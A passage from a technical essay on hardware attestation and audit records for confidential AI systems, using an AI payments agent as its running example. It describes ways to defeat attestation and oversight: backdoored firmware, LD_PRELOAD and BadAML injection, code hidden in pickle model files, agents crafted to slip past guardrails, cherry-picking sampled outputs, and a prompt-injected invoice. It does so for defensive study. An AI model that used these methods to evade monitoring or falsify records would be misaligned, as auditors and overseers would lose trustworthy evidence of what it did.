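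An auditor of old records needs two versions of R. The list from the day of the run shows whether the company was using software approved at the time, and today's list shows whether that software has since turned out to be faulty. If the publisher overwrites its list at each release, the auditor has only today's version.

### A correct value for malicious software

The payments company could write a gateway that doesn't record any calls to one supplier, and publish that gateway's hash as the reference value. The chip would measure the gateway correctly and the hashes would match, but the record would omit the payments the company wanted to hide. An intruder who gets into an honest developer's build system could achieve the same result, because the developer would sign the altered program's hash in good faith.

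A cloud provider's firmware team could reach many more machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Google could easily backdoor any customer's TEE through its boot firmware. There is no evidence that Google has done so, but the argument holds. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* lists the virtual machine's firmware, alongside AMD's secure processor, as part of the root of trust for measurement on SEV-SNP. The chip measures the firmware, and the firmware helps measure what starts after it, so malicious firmware could report the correct hashes for a bootloader and kernel that it had replaced.

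Some measurements have no reference value. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it ACPI tables, which describe the hardware and can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs. An attack called BadAML, published in 2025, used such programs to read and write protected memory. The same article says that TDX firmware can measure these tables but Google publishes no signed values for them. A verifier on Google's cloud may therefore receive the measurement of a malicious table and have no reference value to compare it with.

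### A value that nobody outside can reproduce

Reading source code for backdoors helps an auditor only if that code produced m. On two of the largest clouds, an outsider can't confirm this for the firmware.

Google publishes its firmware files and signs their measurements but keeps the source code private. When someone asked in the forum thread whether the source was available so that others could reproduce the files, the reply was "Not currently". The reason given was that a reproducible build is hard to maintain, since any update to the compiler or to EDK2, the open-source project on which Google's firmware is based, can introduce new differences. The thread is undated, but the source seems to be private still, because Google's newer guide, whose sample output dates from February 2026, relies on Google's signature and doesn't mention source code.

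The user then asked whether customers must ultimately trust that Google's firmware isn't compromised. The respondent didn't dispute this, but pointed out that the signature shows the firmware went through Google's release process and isn't a one-off build that might target a particular customer. That is useful protection against a rogue engineer, but not against Google itself, which runs the release process and holds the signing key.

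The signing process has its own compromises. In the post *gce-tcb-verifier*, deeglaze, the main developer of Google's signing tools, recalls planning to sign the values offline in a secure room. Colleagues vetoed this because it would take too long. Google instead keeps the root key in a cloud hardware security module and signs with ordinary software keys, which it replaces at almost every release. Frequent replacement limits how long a stolen key is useful, but during that time the thief could sign a reference value for any firmware.

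On Azure, by contrast, Microsoft has published the source code of its paravisor, the software layer that the launch measurement covers on TDX. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found no reproducible build and no public evidence linking that source to the program that runs, so an auditor can read the code but cannot tell whether the measurement m was computed from a build of it.

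*KRAB*, a framework for judging how much of a confidential computing system outsiders can verify, grades each layer from 0 (opaque) to 4 (anyone can rebuild it exactly). It gives Google's TDX firmware a 0 and Azure's a 1.

Other companies have done better. VPSBG, a hosting company, publishes its firmware file and hash with the source version, the build tools and a script for rebuilding the firmware. *KRAB* also describes the firmware on Amazon's SEV-SNP machines as reproducible, which contradicts its own claim that large clouds force a grade of 0 or 1. But Amazon's hypervisor inserts hashes of the kernel and the initial file system into the firmware before launch. An outsider can rebuild the firmware but can't independently repeat the insertion, so the final measurement still depends on Amazon's tools.

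### Reproducible builds and build provenance

A build is reproducible if the same source always produces exactly the same file. If s is the source code, t the compiler and other build tools, and c the launch settings of the virtual machine, then

m = Measure(Build(s, t), c).

Anyone who has s, t and c can compute m instead of trusting the supplier's value. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible Coreboot* tests whether builds are reproducible by building each image of coreboot, an open-source firmware, twice under slightly different conditions and comparing the two files. The tests don't vary the build tools, so a compiler that inserts a backdoor would insert it both times.

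A reproducible build lets anyone check that the hash matches the source, but this protects users only if someone independent runs the build and compares the result. Someone also has to read the source and notice any backdoor in it.

Build provenance requires less of the developer. It is a signed statement from a build service that a particular file came from a particular version of the source code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels for how well the service protects that statement from forgery. Outsiders don't have to repeat the build, but they have to trust the service that ran it, so *KRAB* places provenance one grade below a reproducible build.

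The payments record includes a claim of SLSA level 2 and a SHA-256 hash of the built file. An auditor can't compare that hash directly with the launch measurement, which uses SHA-384 and covers the virtual machine's initial memory. To connect them, someone has to calculate the expected launch measurement of a virtual machine containing that file, and the example doesn't show that anyone did.

Another gap is that provenance can be correct and still point to code that outsiders couldn't read when it was built. AgenTrust published TRACE's own software package with provenance that identifies the source repository, the exact version and the build service, but that provenance also lists access to the repository as "private". AgenTrust may have opened the repository since.

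### Signed manifests

A signed manifest gives verifiers reference values in a form they can process automatically. The signature shows who issued the values and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the software is good.

NVIDIA publishes signed manifests for its GPU drivers and firmware, and a verifier compares the GPU's measurements with them. *KRAB* gives every layer of the GPU's software a 0 for reproducibility in its example, so outsiders have little besides these manifests to check the measurements against.

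Suppliers have been slow to agree on a format. deeglaze considered an existing industry format for Google's firmware in 2022 and rejected it, partly because hardly anyone used it and partly because it gave readers no way to find the manifest. The IETF's replacement, CoRIM, which Intel has since adopted for its ownership endorsements, looked too complicated at the time. Google therefore designed its own format, which deeglaze calls "a little embarrassing" and expects Google to abandon eventually. Without a common format, a verifier for a whole AI system needs separate code for each supplier's values, and any of that code can contain mistakes.

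### Publishing every approved release

A supplier could sign a clean build for the public and a backdoored one for a single customer. Both signatures would be valid, and the customer would have no reason to suspect anything.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records the measurement of every production release in a public, append-only log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. A phone sends its request only to a server whose measurement is in the log. If Apple wanted to attack one user with a special build, it would first have to publish that build's measurement where anyone could see it.

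Google's public store of signed files gives weaker protection. Google could add a file for one customer's firmware and delete it a week later, and the checking procedure would not reveal this.

A log of approved software deters secret releases, but a backdoor in the ordinary release would reach everyone and appear in the log like any other version. Every reader also has to see the same log entries, which depends on the sixth premise. In Apple's design, Apple makes the chips, writes the software and runs the servers. The log restricts what Apple can release unnoticed, but users still have to trust Apple's chips to report correctly which release is running.

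### What the verifier decides

A verifier's verdict depends on more than the quote. It can be written as

verdict = V(q, C, R, P),

where q is the quote, C the collateral (the manufacturer's certificates, revocation lists and information about firmware versions), R the reference values and P the verifier's policy. Two honest verifiers can reach different verdicts on the same quote because their C, R or P differ.

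C can easily vary, as Google's guide to checking a TDX quote shows. The user sets one option to download Intel's current collateral and another to check for revoked certificates. A user who left out the revocation check could get a successful result for a quote signed with a key that Intel had already revoked.

P includes the choice between approving exact programs and approving any program with a certain signature. A policy that accepts whatever the developer signs lets updates pass automatically. But the developer's public key then replaces the reference value, and the verifier will accept any future program signed with that key, including a malicious one. *KRAB* points out that such a policy gives no better assurance than the developer's signature, even if the software is reproducible.

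Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party can ask the verifier to attest itself before accepting its verdicts. This helps against an intruder who has altered the verifier's software, but not against a bad policy. The relying party then needs a reference value for the verifier too.

### A raw quote or only a verdict

The TRACE example contains a measurement and the verdict "affirming" but no raw quote. Without the chip's signature over it, the measurement is only a claim by the software that wrote the record, even if it matches an entry on the reader's own list. AgenTrust promises that a reader can verify a record without contacting its issuer, but the example as printed doesn't contain what a reader would need to repeat the hardware check.

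If a record includes the quote and its certificates, an auditor can check it again next year with a newer R and a stricter P, which isn't possible if it includes only the verifier's verdict. The example record gives the address of the verifier's policy but no hash of it, so the verifier's owner could change the policy at that address, and the auditor couldn't tell which version the payments agent had passed. The record already includes a hash of the gateway's policy and could include one of the verifier's policy too.

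There are decent arguments for sending only a verdict. Raw evidence can reveal that a machine runs firmware with a known weakness, which helps attackers. Spina and colleagues also want the verifier to examine the running kernel every minute or so, which could mean reading gigabytes of memory that would be impractical to send over a network. They therefore put the component that compares measurements with reference values inside the TEE or next to it, and send out only signed results.

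Neither argument is strong for a payments audit. A quote is small, and the company can give it to the auditor in confidence. A verifier inside the machine would also be part of the system under audit, so the auditor would need evidence that the machine was running an honest verifier.

### What "affirming" means

TRACE takes the word "affirming" from a draft IETF standard, *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI) (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026). The draft defines four tiers, each with a range of numerical codes that give the reason for assigning that tier. Negative codes are mostly for reasons the standard does not define.

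| Tier | Standard codes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0 and 1 | The verifier makes no assertion |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | The verifier vouches for this aspect |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | The verifier has found a reason for caution |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | The verifier considers this aspect untrustworthy |

The verifier can give a separate code for each of eight aspects: the machine's identity, its configuration, its executable programs, its file system, its hardware, the isolation of its memory, its stored secrets, and the data it receives from outside. The payments record reduces these codes to one word, which loses important detail. For executable programs, code 2 means that only approved ones loaded during and after start-up, while code 3 covers start-up alone. Both count as affirming, but only code 2 covers programs the gateway loaded later in the day.

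Under a strict reading of the draft, the payments agent would probably not get an affirming code for everything. Genuine hardware with known vulnerabilities gets a 32, a warning code, and AMD's current servers have a memory weakness that no update can fix. Data from sources without attestation, such as an ordinary tool server, also gets a 32.

The draft lets a verifier leave out any aspect. Voit and colleagues give an example of a simple policy that accepts a machine if all of a particular verifier's recent claims about it are affirming. A verifier could satisfy that policy by reporting on the hardware and omitting the software. A careful relying party would list the aspects it requires and treat a missing one as a failure.

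The draft also does not require the verifier to show how it reached a code, and it treats proof of that reasoning as out of scope. It leaves it to the verifier to publish what kinds of evaluation it performs. The May 2026 version expired on 19 November, the date stated in the draft.

### Checking the quote yourself or using a service

Spina and colleagues distinguish evidence by what the relying party must trust to accept it. This may be only the chip maker's certificates, or it may also include a cloud provider that checks the quote and issues a signed verdict, or a checking service that the chip maker runs. They require systems to disclose which arrangement applies to each piece of evidence, because one record can combine several. For example, a CPU quote might come with only AMD's certificates, while the GPU's evidence comes as a verdict from NVIDIA's service.

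| Who checks the quote | Whom the relying party has to trust for the verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The relying party | Its own staff and tools | It has to keep C, R and P up to date |
| The cloud provider | The provider, as judge of its own firmware | The provider may not disclose how it decides |
| The chip maker | The maker, as judge of its own flaws | A lenient rating affects every customer |
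| The company under audit | The company | The verdict adds nothing to the company's word |

Using a verification service is reasonable for a company that already trusts its cloud provider with its data. *KRAB* treats this choice as legitimate as long as the company states it openly. Outsiders can also test the services. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, tested how TDX virtual machines on Google's cloud interact with Google's and Intel's verification services. Such a test can find flaws, but it can't show how a service will evaluate a quote a year later.

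An auditor who distrusts the operator has more reason to check the quote independently. Google's tools for this are open source and run on the user's own computer, though they still download certificates from Intel and firmware values from Google. Running the check locally prevents a service from misreporting the result, but it can't correct a reference value that was wrong when it arrived. Using two services has the same limit if both get their values from the same supplier.

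### The effect on the record

If this premise fails, the record remains authentic and the quote can still be fresh, but the auditor can no longer infer from "a program with this hash started" that "the approved gateway started". If nobody independent can connect the hash to known source code, the auditor has learned only that the program matches a number its supplier provided. If the program is malicious, the conclusion that the approved gateway started may be false, and so may everything the program wrote in the record. The payments record could also be missing calls, since the gateway itself controls which ones it records.

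A stolen chip key usually lets a forger impersonate one machine, but a bad reference value for the gateway affects all the company's servers. A bad value for a cloud provider's firmware release could affect every customer whose virtual machines use it. Better locks and newer processors wouldn't protect against bad reference values.

The damage is easier to trace than the damage from a key theft, though, because the quotes are still accurate. Once a build is known to be malicious, an auditor who kept the quotes can search them for its hash and find which machines ran it and which records it signed. An auditor who kept only the verdicts depends on the verifier having kept the quotes. Neither auditor can reconstruct payments that the malicious gateway never recorded.

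A dishonest verifier does less harm if the quotes are kept. It can approve a program that isn't in R, but it deceives only the relying parties that accept its verdicts. Anyone with the quote and an independent copy of R can show that the verdict was wrong. The auditor of the payments agent should therefore ask the company for the quote behind each record, and get the gateway's reference value from someone other than the company.

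## The measurement covers the AI system and is tied to its output

If the auditor has a quote for every record and got the gateway's reference value from the open-source project instead of the payments company, they can conclude that the approved gateway started on a genuine AMD server. But the customer's complaint is about a payment made hours later, which depended on a model, a prompt, a policy file and an outside tool. The gateway's hash may cover only some of these.

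Closing this gap requires the fifth premise, which has two conditions. Coverage means that the measurement includes everything that can change the system's behaviour. Binding means that the evidence ties a particular output, at a particular time, to that measured state.

Taken literally, full coverage is impossible, because a customer's request changes what the agent does and nobody can measure the request in advance. Let the output be

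y = F(S, x, e),

where S is everything fixed before the request arrives (code, model weights, prompts, policy files and settings), x is the request, and e is whatever else comes in during the run, such as a tool's answer or data from the host. Coverage then requires that the measurement accounts for all of S, and that the measured code stops x and e from rewriting S. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives developers a similar rule: anything a TEE loads must either belong to the measured boot process or count as potentially hostile.

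### Extending the launch measurement

The chip hashes only what the host loads as the virtual machine starts. A language model is usually loaded later, so software that the chip has already measured has to measure the model.

One public example is Private Processing, the WhatsApp service that came up earlier because of the relay flaw. Users can ask it to summarise their unread messages, for instance, and Meta designed it so that Meta itself can't read them. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in its edition of October 2026, describes the chain. AMD's secure processor hashes the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small initial file system. That file system contains the hash of the main file system and checks it. The main file system contains an agent that checks each application, model and prompt against a signed proof that an outside company has logged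 it. The agent collects these proofs in a bundle b. It then requests a quote whose field d contains hashes of the bundle and of the connection's public key k:

d = (H(k), H(b)).

In a design like this, the launch measurement m can stay the same when the model changes, so a relying party who only compares m with reference values learns little about the model. They also have to open the bundle, check that its hash appears in d, and compare its contents with what they expected. The entries in the bundle are reliable only because measured code wrote them.

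### Weights, prompts and policy files

The draft on continuous attestation by Spina and colleagues points out that a model's weights can exceed 100 GB, so hashing them at every start would take too long. It proposes authenticated encryption instead, which adds a short tag to the encrypted file so that decryption fails if anyone has changed a byte. The system has to decrypt the weights anyway, so the check adds little work.

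This detects changes to a file as well as hashing does, but it doesn't identify the model as a hash would, although the draft calls the two equivalent. Anyone with the encryption key can encrypt different weights and attach a valid tag, and in the payments example the company under audit probably holds that key. To identify the model, the auditor also needs either a digest of the weights, which the draft recommends recording, or the model publisher's signature.

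The draft also treats weights as data, but weight files can sometimes contain executable code. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* that Private Processing loaded its models from pickle files, a Python format that can run arbitrary code when a program opens it. A Meta engineer could have hidden code in a model file that leaked users' messages, and the file's hash would still have matched the one in the log. Only reviewers under a non-disclosure agreement could see the files, and even they might have missed the code, because attackers know how to disguise it. Meta has since fixed this.

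A few lines of text can change an agent's behavior as much as new weights can. Spina and colleagues want the system to hash its system prompts, filter rules and safety policies as it loads them, and recommend keeping these in separate files so that each has its own hash. Meta's bundle includes proofs for prompts, but Meta keeps both prompts and models private, so a user can confirm that the prompt is one Meta has logged but can't read its instructions.

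The measurement can also omit program code. Much AI software is written in Python, which can load or generate code during a run, and Spina and colleagues warn that tools for hashing files may miss that code.

### GPU programs and outside tools

When Hess and colleagues reviewed Private Processing in February 2025, its language-model servers didn't verify NVIDIA's attestation of the GPU. According to Meta's later description, the virtual machine checks the GPU's report at start-up and shuts down if the check fails.

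A GPU report covers the GPU's firmware and configuration, but not the programs that do the model's arithmetic. Those come from the virtual machine, so the CPU's evidence has to cover them. Meta logs the model runtime's "kernel cache" as a separate item, presumably because it holds compiled GPU programs. Meta also acknowledges that data travels unencrypted between H100 GPUs, which it treats as a privacy risk. Someone able to alter that data could presumably also change the output without changing any measurement.

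Outside tools are harder to cover, because their code runs on someone else's machine. Spina and colleagues propose a signed list of the databases and document collections that an agent may consult, and a check during the run that it connects to nothing else. This limits where e can come from, but an approved source can still return a false answer. An invoice with hidden instructions could also lead the payments agent to pay the wrong account. The draft places such prompt injection attacks outside the scope of infrastructure attestation. The record of the payment would be accurate, because the approved agent did make it.

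### What reviewers found in WhatsApp's service

Companies rarely publish security reviews of confidential AI services, so the ones for Private Processing are valuable. Meta commissioned reviews from the consultancies Trail of Bits and NCC Group before launch. Hess and colleagues, the Trail of Bits team, had full access to the source code and the deployed machines. They reported 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. NCC Group found another 21, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. NCC Group also published a review of Google's Private AI Compute in 2025.

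One of the high-severity problems was that no measurement covered the disk image of configuration files that the host gave each virtual machine. One file set environment variables, the named settings that a program receives when it starts. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load extra code before its own.

A Meta engineer with access to the host could therefore put a malicious program on the disk, name it as if it were a transparency proof, and set LD_PRELOAD to point to it. The virtual machine would copy this file in and run it with full privileges. The program could then replace the main service with a version that sent users' messages out through the logs, and the service would still pass attestation.

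Meta now restricts the characters these variables may contain and checks for LD_PRELOAD. By launch it had fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly addressed four. The other eight were of low or informational severity, and Trail of Bits published Meta's reasons for not fixing them.

The review made Private Processing safer, but it is less reassuring about services that have not been reviewed. Trail of Bits expects other TEE services to have similar flaws. An outsider comparing hashes could not have noticed the problem, because the launch measurement was correct throughout.

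### BadAML

A service can run without a configuration file, but not easily without ACPI tables, the hardware descriptions that the host supplies. These tables contain small programs in a language called AML, and the BadAML attack mentioned earlier uses those programs.

An attacker who controls the host writes a malicious AML program and passes it to the virtual machine through a channel that hypervisors have long used to send hardware settings. The virtual machine's kernel runs the program, which has access to memory and overwrites part of the kernel with the attacker's code. *BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on Linux and Windows without affecting attestation. The attack needs no flaw in the processor, so AMD's and Intel's firmware updates don't address it. Corgea's advisory *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* lists a product for confidential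 containers among those affected, although the product's designers had assumed from the start that the host might be hostile.

One possible fix is to measure the tables, but Takekoshi and colleagues ask who would audit them, since they come from an untrusted cloud. Turning off ACPI would break compatibility, and closing the channel would make virtual machines harder to configure.

Their own solution is a sandbox that blocks AML programs from the encrypted memory, where a confidential virtual machine holds its code and data. Legitimate AML programs only need the unencrypted memory that the machine shares with devices. The sandbox stopped the attack and let normal programs work on all 18 combinations of cloud, processor and operating system that the researchers tested. Each memory access by an AML program took 14.7% longer on Linux and 75.8% longer on Windows, but these accesses are few and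 mostly happen at start-up.

The sandbox seems the better approach for a record, because an auditor doesn't need a reference value for the host's table and only has to know that the measured kernel included the sandbox. Most kernels probably don't include one yet. In April 2026, Foing was still proposing a similar guard for Linux in a patch titled *ACPI: block AML access to confidential VM private memory*. Meta instead changed its bootloader to check the tables.

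### Proof that a guardrail ran

A developer may not accept measurement of the whole system, because it can mean revealing how the agent works. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a system that keeps the agent secret and proves only that a particular guardrail ran. A guardrail is software that checks an AI's inputs, outputs or tool calls and blocks those that break its rules.

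A wrapper program containing the open-source guardrail starts in a TEE, which measures it. The developer's private agent enters afterwards as secret data. All of the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the wrapper. For each request x and response y, the wrapper obtains a signed attestation with

d = H(x, y).

The user computes the wrapper's expected measurement from its source code and checks it, along with d and the signature.

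Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro. Running in the TEE made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mostly because Nitro had to hold the whole system in memory. The user's check caught all 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code, all 100 attempts to alter the attestation, and all 100 attempts to alter the response.

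These tests show that the signatures and hashes work as they should, but the doubt was about the agent, which nobody has measured. If the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts from the developer, with no executable code.

The guardrail's own model wasn't in the TEE either. For content safety, the wrapper called Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, through an outside company's service. The proof covers the code that made the call, but the user has to trust that the company really ran Llama Guard 3. Jin and colleagues say openly that it is up to the verifier whether to trust the company.

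### What a policy hash doesn't prove

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof of a guardrail as proof of safety. In their experiments, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of the content it flagged was safe. A malicious developer can also study the open-source guardrail and design an agent whose harmful answers get past it, and the attestation for those answers would still be valid.

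The same applies to the policy hash in the payments record. It identifies a file, and with good coverage it shows that the gateway loaded that file. If the policy limits each payment to $1,000, an agent could still make fifty payments of $999 to the same account, and the gateway would correctly approve them all. To judge the policy, the auditor has to read it and consider what it allows. They also have to check the payments, because even a sensible policy can allow a payment for the wrong invoice.

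Jin and colleagues hope the research community will agree on which guardrails are best practice, since most users can't judge a guardrail from its code. That would help users choose, but attackers have had plenty of time to study a popular guardrail.

### Measuring again while the system runs

Even if the measurement covers the whole system at start-up, someone may break into the system later. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) points out that Linux in a confidential virtual machine is as vulnerable to malicious input as Linux anywhere else. The hardware keeps out the host and other virtual machines, but it doesn't protect against flaws in the software that reads a customer's message.

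Spina and colleagues address this with continuous attestation. Three of Thomas's co-authors also worked on their draft, which divides the evidence into layers. The platform layer covers the chip and its firmware, and the image layer covers the software, including the AI files. The runtime layer adds repeated checks, by default every 60 seconds. These compare important kernel tables with their values at start-up, and look for unexpected kernel modules and for programs or network connections that aren't on an approved list. If a check fails, the operator's systems can withdraw the keys the agent needs to work. A machine that sends nothing for two intervals counts as having failed.

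The slowdown seems bearable. Thomas and colleagues measured one of about 1.3% in a system they built on similar principles, although that system filtered messages between two networks rather than providing an AI service.

A bigger problem is that an attacker can act between checks. Thomas and colleagues describe attestation as a game in which the attacker may repair any corruption before the next measurement. Their kernel check works because most attackers want to keep control, which requires a lasting change to the kernel. An attacker who wants one fraudulent payment may need control for less than a second, and a check every minute would probably miss it.

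Some attacks would get past a check no matter how often it ran. Spina and colleagues give the example of an attacker who changes a value in memory that marks a user as an administrator. This starts no new program and changes no kernel table. In the payments gateway, the equivalent would be changing a stored "refuse" to "permit".

Continuous attestation is still a clear improvement for a machine that runs for months, because it shortens the time an intruder can expect to go unnoticed. An auditor should treat each check as evidence about a single moment and ask how much time separated the payment from the nearest check.

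### How an output gets into the quote

A measurement that covers the AI system does not, on its own, give the auditor reason to think that the system produced the listed payments. The payments record connects the two through a record-signing key. The quote commits to this key, and the key signs each record.

A system can also put the output straight into the quote. The relying party first sends a nonce n, the unpredictable number described earlier. When the measured software has produced its output y, it computes

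d = H(y ‖ n)

and asks the chip for a quote over m and d. The relying party checks the chip's signature, compares m with the reference value, and recomputes d from the output it received and the nonce it sent. If anyone has altered the output, the hashes differ. They also differ if someone replays an old quote, because it contains an old nonce. Including the request x in the hash prevents anyone from presenting a genuine answer to a different question.

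Generating a new quote for every output is slower than signing with a stored key, but it protects against theft of that key. A thief who has copied the payments gateway's record-signing key can forge records on a laptop. If each record needed its own quote, the thief would have to get back inside the TEE for every forgery.

Neither method detects a program that changed after launch. The chip signs the stored m, so software that an attacker has altered can request a quote over any output. The quote would contain a current nonce but a measurement taken before the alteration.

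When Trail of Bits reviewed Private Processing, its attestation contained neither a timestamp nor a nonce, a random number sent by the user's phone. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its attestation and keys, then used them to run a fake server anywhere for as long as they liked. Users' phones would have accepted the fake server and sent it their messages. Meta now includes a nonce from the phone in every attestation.

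A GPU adds a second quote, which must be connected to the CPU's. Spina and colleagues require the GPU's nonce to be computable from the same values as the CPU's, so that nobody can pair a new CPU quote with an old GPU quote. This wouldn't have stopped the borrowed-GPU attack in TEE.fail, because someone with a forged CPU quote can have the borrowed GPU sign the new nonce.

### Sokolov's experiment

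Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested binding for a signed record of an AI agent's action. The experiment used an emulated TPM, a program that imitates the security chip. A TPM keeps measurements in registers, and software can add to a register but not overwrite it:

new value = H(old value ‖ new measurement).

The final value therefore depends on all the measurements and their order. Sokolov used one register for the model and included a hash of the action's outcome and a fresh nonce in the signed quote. A small verifier then checked four cases.

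| Case | Verdict | What the verifier found |
|---|---|---|
| Approved state, fresh nonce | Attested | Everything matched |
| A different measurement in the model's register | Contested | Valid signature, but the registers differed from the reference |
| An old quote in reply to a new nonce | Expired | The nonce didn't match |
| A forged outcome with a genuine quote | Rejected | The outcome didn't match the quote |

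If the model had been swapped, the agent's own record would still show a properly authorised action, and only the registers would reveal that a different model had run. Sokolov compares the agent's record to a logbook written by the crew, and the hardware evidence to a sealed flight recorder.

Sokolov acknowledges several limits. An emulated chip offers no hardware protection, so the result doesn't show whether a real machine would resist tampering by its owner. The action record was artificial, and the verifier didn't check manufacturers' certificates. A labelled hash stood in for the model, so the test didn't measure any weights. It also covered only one way for evidence to expire.

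The experiment shows that the binding step works and is easy to build. Sokolov doesn't present the step as new, since Intel's SGX has a field for the same purpose. The harder task, which the experiment assumes is already done, is to get a real model's weights into the register and make sure that only those weights produce the answers.

### Putting a date on an output

A nonce limits how old a quote can be, but it doesn't show exactly when the output was produced, because software could store an answer for a week before requesting the quote. The auditor has to rely on the measured code to request the quote promptly. The relying party also has to choose the nonce, since an operator who chooses it can prepare the quote at any time.

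For a payment, the bank could send the nonce. Later, the auditor would have to trust the bank's account of when it did so.

The other option is a better clock. Meta's virtual machines get the time from an authenticated internet service when they start, then count forward with a counter in AMD's processor that the host can't influence. This avoids the usual weakness of an operator-controlled clock, as long as nobody has altered the software that reads the time.

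The mismatched dates in the TRACE example show why a date needs outside support. The issue time, counted in seconds since the start of 1970, falls on 23 June 2025, which began at 1,750,636,800 seconds. The date in the log address is exactly 365 days later.

Both dates could be correct, because a log entry shows only that a record existed by a certain date. A company could make a record in 2025 and log it a year later. The mismatch in the example is surely a slip, but with a real record like this, an auditor would know only that the payment could have happened at any time in that year. A nonce from the bank would set the earliest date for the quote, much as the log sets the latest date for the record.

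### Running the model again

With most language models, an auditor who doubts an output can't check it by giving the same request to the same model and comparing the answers.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and most services then pick one at random according to those probabilities. A second run can therefore give a different answer even when the system is working correctly. To repeat the choices, the auditor needs the sampling settings and the exact state of the random-number generator when the answer began. Sokolov proposes measuring these along with the model. The seed, the number that starts the generator, can replace the exact state only if the system resets the generator for each answer and always uses the same algorithm.

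Even a model that always picks the most probable word may not repeat itself, because computers round the results of arithmetic. In the usual 64-bit format,

(1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) = 1.

A GPU adds up many numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the hardware and software, and a different order can slightly change the result. When two words are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one ranks first. Every later word depends on that choice, so the answers can diverge completely. Sokolov concludes that exact repetition requires fixing the whole numerical pipeline as well as the random numbers.

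Binding still works with random sampling, because it covers the answer that the system gave. But the auditor can no longer check the hardware evidence independently by rerunning the system, since a different payment decision could be due to chance. An auditor with the weights could still calculate how probable the recorded answer was, and a very improbable answer would call for an explanation.

Because sampling is random, a dishonest operator can also send the same request repeatedly until the model gives the desired answer, then present only that one. The quote for that answer would be genuine, with a correct measurement and output hash. The auditor would have to know about the discarded attempts to see the problem.

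### The effect on the record

When coverage fails, the record correctly shows that a real chip signed the quote and that the approved software started, but the payments may have come from different weights, a different prompt, or code that the host added afterwards. The record remains authentic and may be fresh, but the auditor can't rely on its accuracy. Its list of tool calls may also be incomplete, because the added code could leave some out.

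After this kind of failure, it's hard to tell which old records are still reliable. An auditor can search for a malicious build by its hash, but a gateway attacked through an unmeasured file has the same hash as one that wasn't attacked. Once the gap becomes public, the auditor can find every record from software with that gap, but the quotes won't show which of those machines were attacked. Host logs might help if the auditor has reason to trust whoever kept them.

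A failure of binding is easier to detect. If the quote commits to the output, anyone who has both can recompute d and check whether they match. If the quote commits only to a key, a verifier can check that the key signed the record but has to assume that the key never left the gateway. If the quote commits to neither, the company can attach a genuine quote from a well-run machine to any list of payments.

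## The log is append-only, the same for everyone, complete and watched

An accurate record, tied to its output, covers only one run. The payments company could still withhold a second record from the same afternoon, or show the bank one set of records and the auditor another. A public log should prevent both, and should also show that a record existed by a certain date.

The sixth premise combines four claims about the log, which words like "immutable" and "tamper-proof" tend to blur.

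| Claim | What it rules out | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only | Someone changes or removes an old entry unnoticed | Hashes, if a reader kept an earlier state of the log |
| The same for everyone | Two readers see different histories | Readers who compare what they saw, or witnesses |
| Complete | An event never reaches the log | Control of every route to the event, or an outside list of events |
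| Watched | A suspicious entry sits unread | People with a reason to look and the means to understand entries |

The claims can fail separately. A log might preserve every entry perfectly and contain only half of the agent's payments.

These four properties don't guarantee that an entry is true. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, point out that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it. If the gateway miscounts its tool calls, the log will preserve the wrong count.

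### A Merkle tree with eight entries

A hash chain makes changes to old entries detectable, but connecting an entry to the latest link requires recomputing every link in between. Public logs typically use a Merkle tree instead, which reduces the work to a few hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines the version described here, designed for logs of website certificates.

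The log operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, called the root:

```
                      root
                 /            \
            h₁₋₄                h₅₋₈
           /    \              /    \
       h₁₋₂      h₃₋₄      h₅₋₆      h₇₋₈
       /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
      h₁  h₂    h₃  h₄    h₅  h₆    h₇  h₈
```

For entry eᵢ, the bottom hash is hᵢ = H(0 ‖ eᵢ), and every hash above it is H(1 ‖ left ‖ right). The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off two joined hashes as an entry. The operator then signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed statement is called a checkpoint, or a signed tree head in some standards.

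Suppose the payments record is entry 6. The auditor has the record and can compute h₆. To prove that the record is in the log, the operator supplies three more hashes: h₅, h₇₋₈ and h₁₋₄. The auditor computes

h₅₋₆ = H(1 ‖ h₅ ‖ h₆),
h₅₋₈ = H(1 ‖ h₅₋₆ ‖ h₇₋₈),
root = H(1 ‖ h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈),

and compares the result with the signed root. The three hashes are an inclusion proof. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about twenty.

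A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries:

root₆ = H(1 ‖ h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₆).

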